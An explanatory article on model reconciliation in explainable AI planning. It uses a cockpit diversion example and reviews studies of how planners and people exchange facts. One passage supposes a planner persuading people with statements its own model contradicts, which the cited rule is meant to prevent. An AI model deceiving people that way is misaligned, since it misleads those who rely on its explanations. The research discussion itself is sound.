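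Explaining a full route would be harder. Aircraft are hybrid systems, in which quantities such as fuel change continuously while other things, such as the autopilot's mode, switch. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. It also questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. A crew may only need to know why B is better than the airport they had in mind.

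### When the crew knows something the machine does not

Suppose the crew also knows that B is filling up with diverted aircraft, which adds 20 to its cost. The planner, like the assistant in the Hanover experiment, has no data on this traffic.

| | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew before any explanation | 20 | 60 | 32 | A |
| Crew after all three of the planner's facts | 50 | 45 | 37 | C |
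| Machine | 50 | 25 | 37 | B |

C is the best airport when every true fact is included. The crew would choose C after hearing the planner's three facts, but this would count as a failure under the definition of a complete explanation because the crew still does not prefer B.

Chakraborti and colleagues allow only changes that bring the listener's model closer to the planner's. The only change left is to remove the traffic from the crew's model. If the crew also learns about the closure and the storm, the cost is 25 for B, 50 for A and 32 for C, and the explanation is complete. Every complete explanation in this example removes the traffic, so the crew would have to give up a true fact to agree on a worse airport.

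Later work also includes removing facts in its formal definition of an explanation. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives a logical version, in which an explanation consists of statements to add from the machine's knowledge and statements to remove from the person's. Removal makes sense when the person is wrong, for example about a storm that has already passed. The definition does not distinguish such cases from those in which the machine is missing something.

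Explanations must agree with the planner's model because, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, a planner could otherwise persuade people with statements that its own model contradicts. This rule prevents such deception but does not ensure that the planner's model is correct. The researchers also mention that a person might respond by negotiating a change to the planner's model, but their method does not calculate such changes.

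A planner with no term for traffic would probably not detect that the crew had considered traffic. It would report the closure and the storm and incorrectly calculate that the crew must now prefer B. The crew's continued preference for C might be the only sign that the planner was missing something, and an interface that treated this preference as a failure to understand would discard that evidence.

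### When the planner does not know what the crew thinks

The examples so far assume that the planner has a complete copy of the crew's model, which no cockpit system has. One response is to prepare an explanation that works for several possible listeners. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) reports that Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati did this in 2018 for a set of possible human models. In the first three-airport example, the captain might not know that A is closed, while the first officer has heard it on the radio. The first officer needs to hear only about the storm, but telling both pilots both facts makes B the best choice for each.

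Computing the difference gets harder as the number of possibilities grows. According to *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), the machine then has to ask the person many questions or provide a lot of information. Neither approach suits a crew flying a damaged aircraft.

The machine can also estimate the crew's model from conversation. The method in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) starts by giving every possible human model the same probability, then updates the probabilities as the person argues with the machine. If there are three facts that the crew may or may not know, there are eight possible models, each with a starting probability of 1/8. If the captain asks to land at A because its runway is open, the four models in which the crew knows about the closure become much less likely. The method assumes that the person and the machine share a vocabulary. If that vocabulary had no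 term for traffic, none of the eight models would include it.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need a prior model of the person. The person asks about a decision, the machine gives a reason, and each can object to the other's arguments. The conversation ends when the person says they understand, whether or not they agree. That suits a crew, since a captain can understand why the planner chose B and still fly to C. But the method is meant to help the person understand the machine, so a captain could tell the planner about the traffic and it could still recommend B.

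Agreement can also end a conversation too early. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) gives the example of a robot and a person discussing a plan for stacking blocks. They stop once the plan is optimal in both models, although they still disagree about what one of the actions requires. The robot can't discover this disagreement because it doesn't affect the plan they agreed on.

### Letting people correct the machine

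*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either side starts with a correct model. In its design, a person can interrupt the robot, and the robot can ask for a reason when the person does something unexpected. A language model then works out which side is missing a fact. If it is the person, the robot explains the fact and asks the person to repeat the explanation, much as pilots read back a controller's instructions.

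In the three-airport example, the planner would learn about the traffic from the crew, the crew would learn the other three facts from the planner, and both would choose C. But Moorman and colleagues' proposed experiment gives each side only true facts, so that combining the two lists always produces the right answer. If the crew's traffic report were an hour old and the traffic at B had since cleared, combining the lists would lead both to choose C even though B was better. The experiment would use SAGAT questions to measure what people knew, but the paper reports no results.

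Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets people correct the model used by a robot arm on a wheelchair, described in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. If the robot refuses to open a drawer, the user can ask why. If it answers that the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the robot's model.

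The researchers, most of them from DLR, tested the software on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had not located an object. It was right 79 per cent of the time when explaining which condition for an action was missing, and 78 per cent when suggesting how to recover. Some errors came from the robot's labels, such as the IKEA product name for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on missing conditions from 79 to 92 per cent. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the same language model that wrote them. The study did not test whether users found the system helpful.

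Two of the robot's limits would matter in a cockpit. First, users could correct facts about the current scene, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often requires an expert. Similarly, pilots in the Hanover experiment could edit the assistant's criteria but not add one for traffic. Second, the software can accept a user's correction without independent evidence. If the captain mistakenly said that A was open, a planner built this way would treat it as open.

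### What people do with an explanation

In follow-up experiments, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain and understand plans in this way. First, 22 students had to justify a robot's route to a teammate who had an out-of-date map of a disaster site. The 12 who could give as much information as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal explanations. So people can produce minimal explanations, but do not necessarily prefer them when they can include more.

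In the second experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best available, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. But the explanations always brought their map closer to the robot's, and every route could be followed. Nobody could have caught the robot relying on a bad map, which is the case that matters most for a crew.

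About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was the best on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to scoring that encouraged caution and partly to the effort of finding the best route. The method's definition of a complete explanation assumes the listener can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Comparing three totals is easy, but pilots don't know such totals offhand.

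People may also change more of their beliefs than an explanation requires. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 62, 60 and 60 people. Participants read a few everyday statements, then a fact that contradicted what those statements implied. In the third experiment, they also read an explanation and chose which statements to keep, change or discard. They made an average of 2.1 or 2.9 changes, depending on the type of problem, when one would have been enough, and 3.8 when two would have been enough.

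If pilots revise their beliefs more than they need to, as people solving puzzles online did, a planner could misjudge the effect of a minimal explanation, although pilots discussing familiar airports may behave differently. Suppose a forecast headwind accounts for 10 of the 32 penalty points the crew gives C. The planner tells the crew that A is closed and that the storm at B has passed. The captain had expected the storm to last all evening, so she concludes that the whole forecast is wrong and stops counting the headwind too. In her model, C's total falls to 22, below B's 25, and she heads for C. The planner could discover this by asking which airport she now prefers and why.
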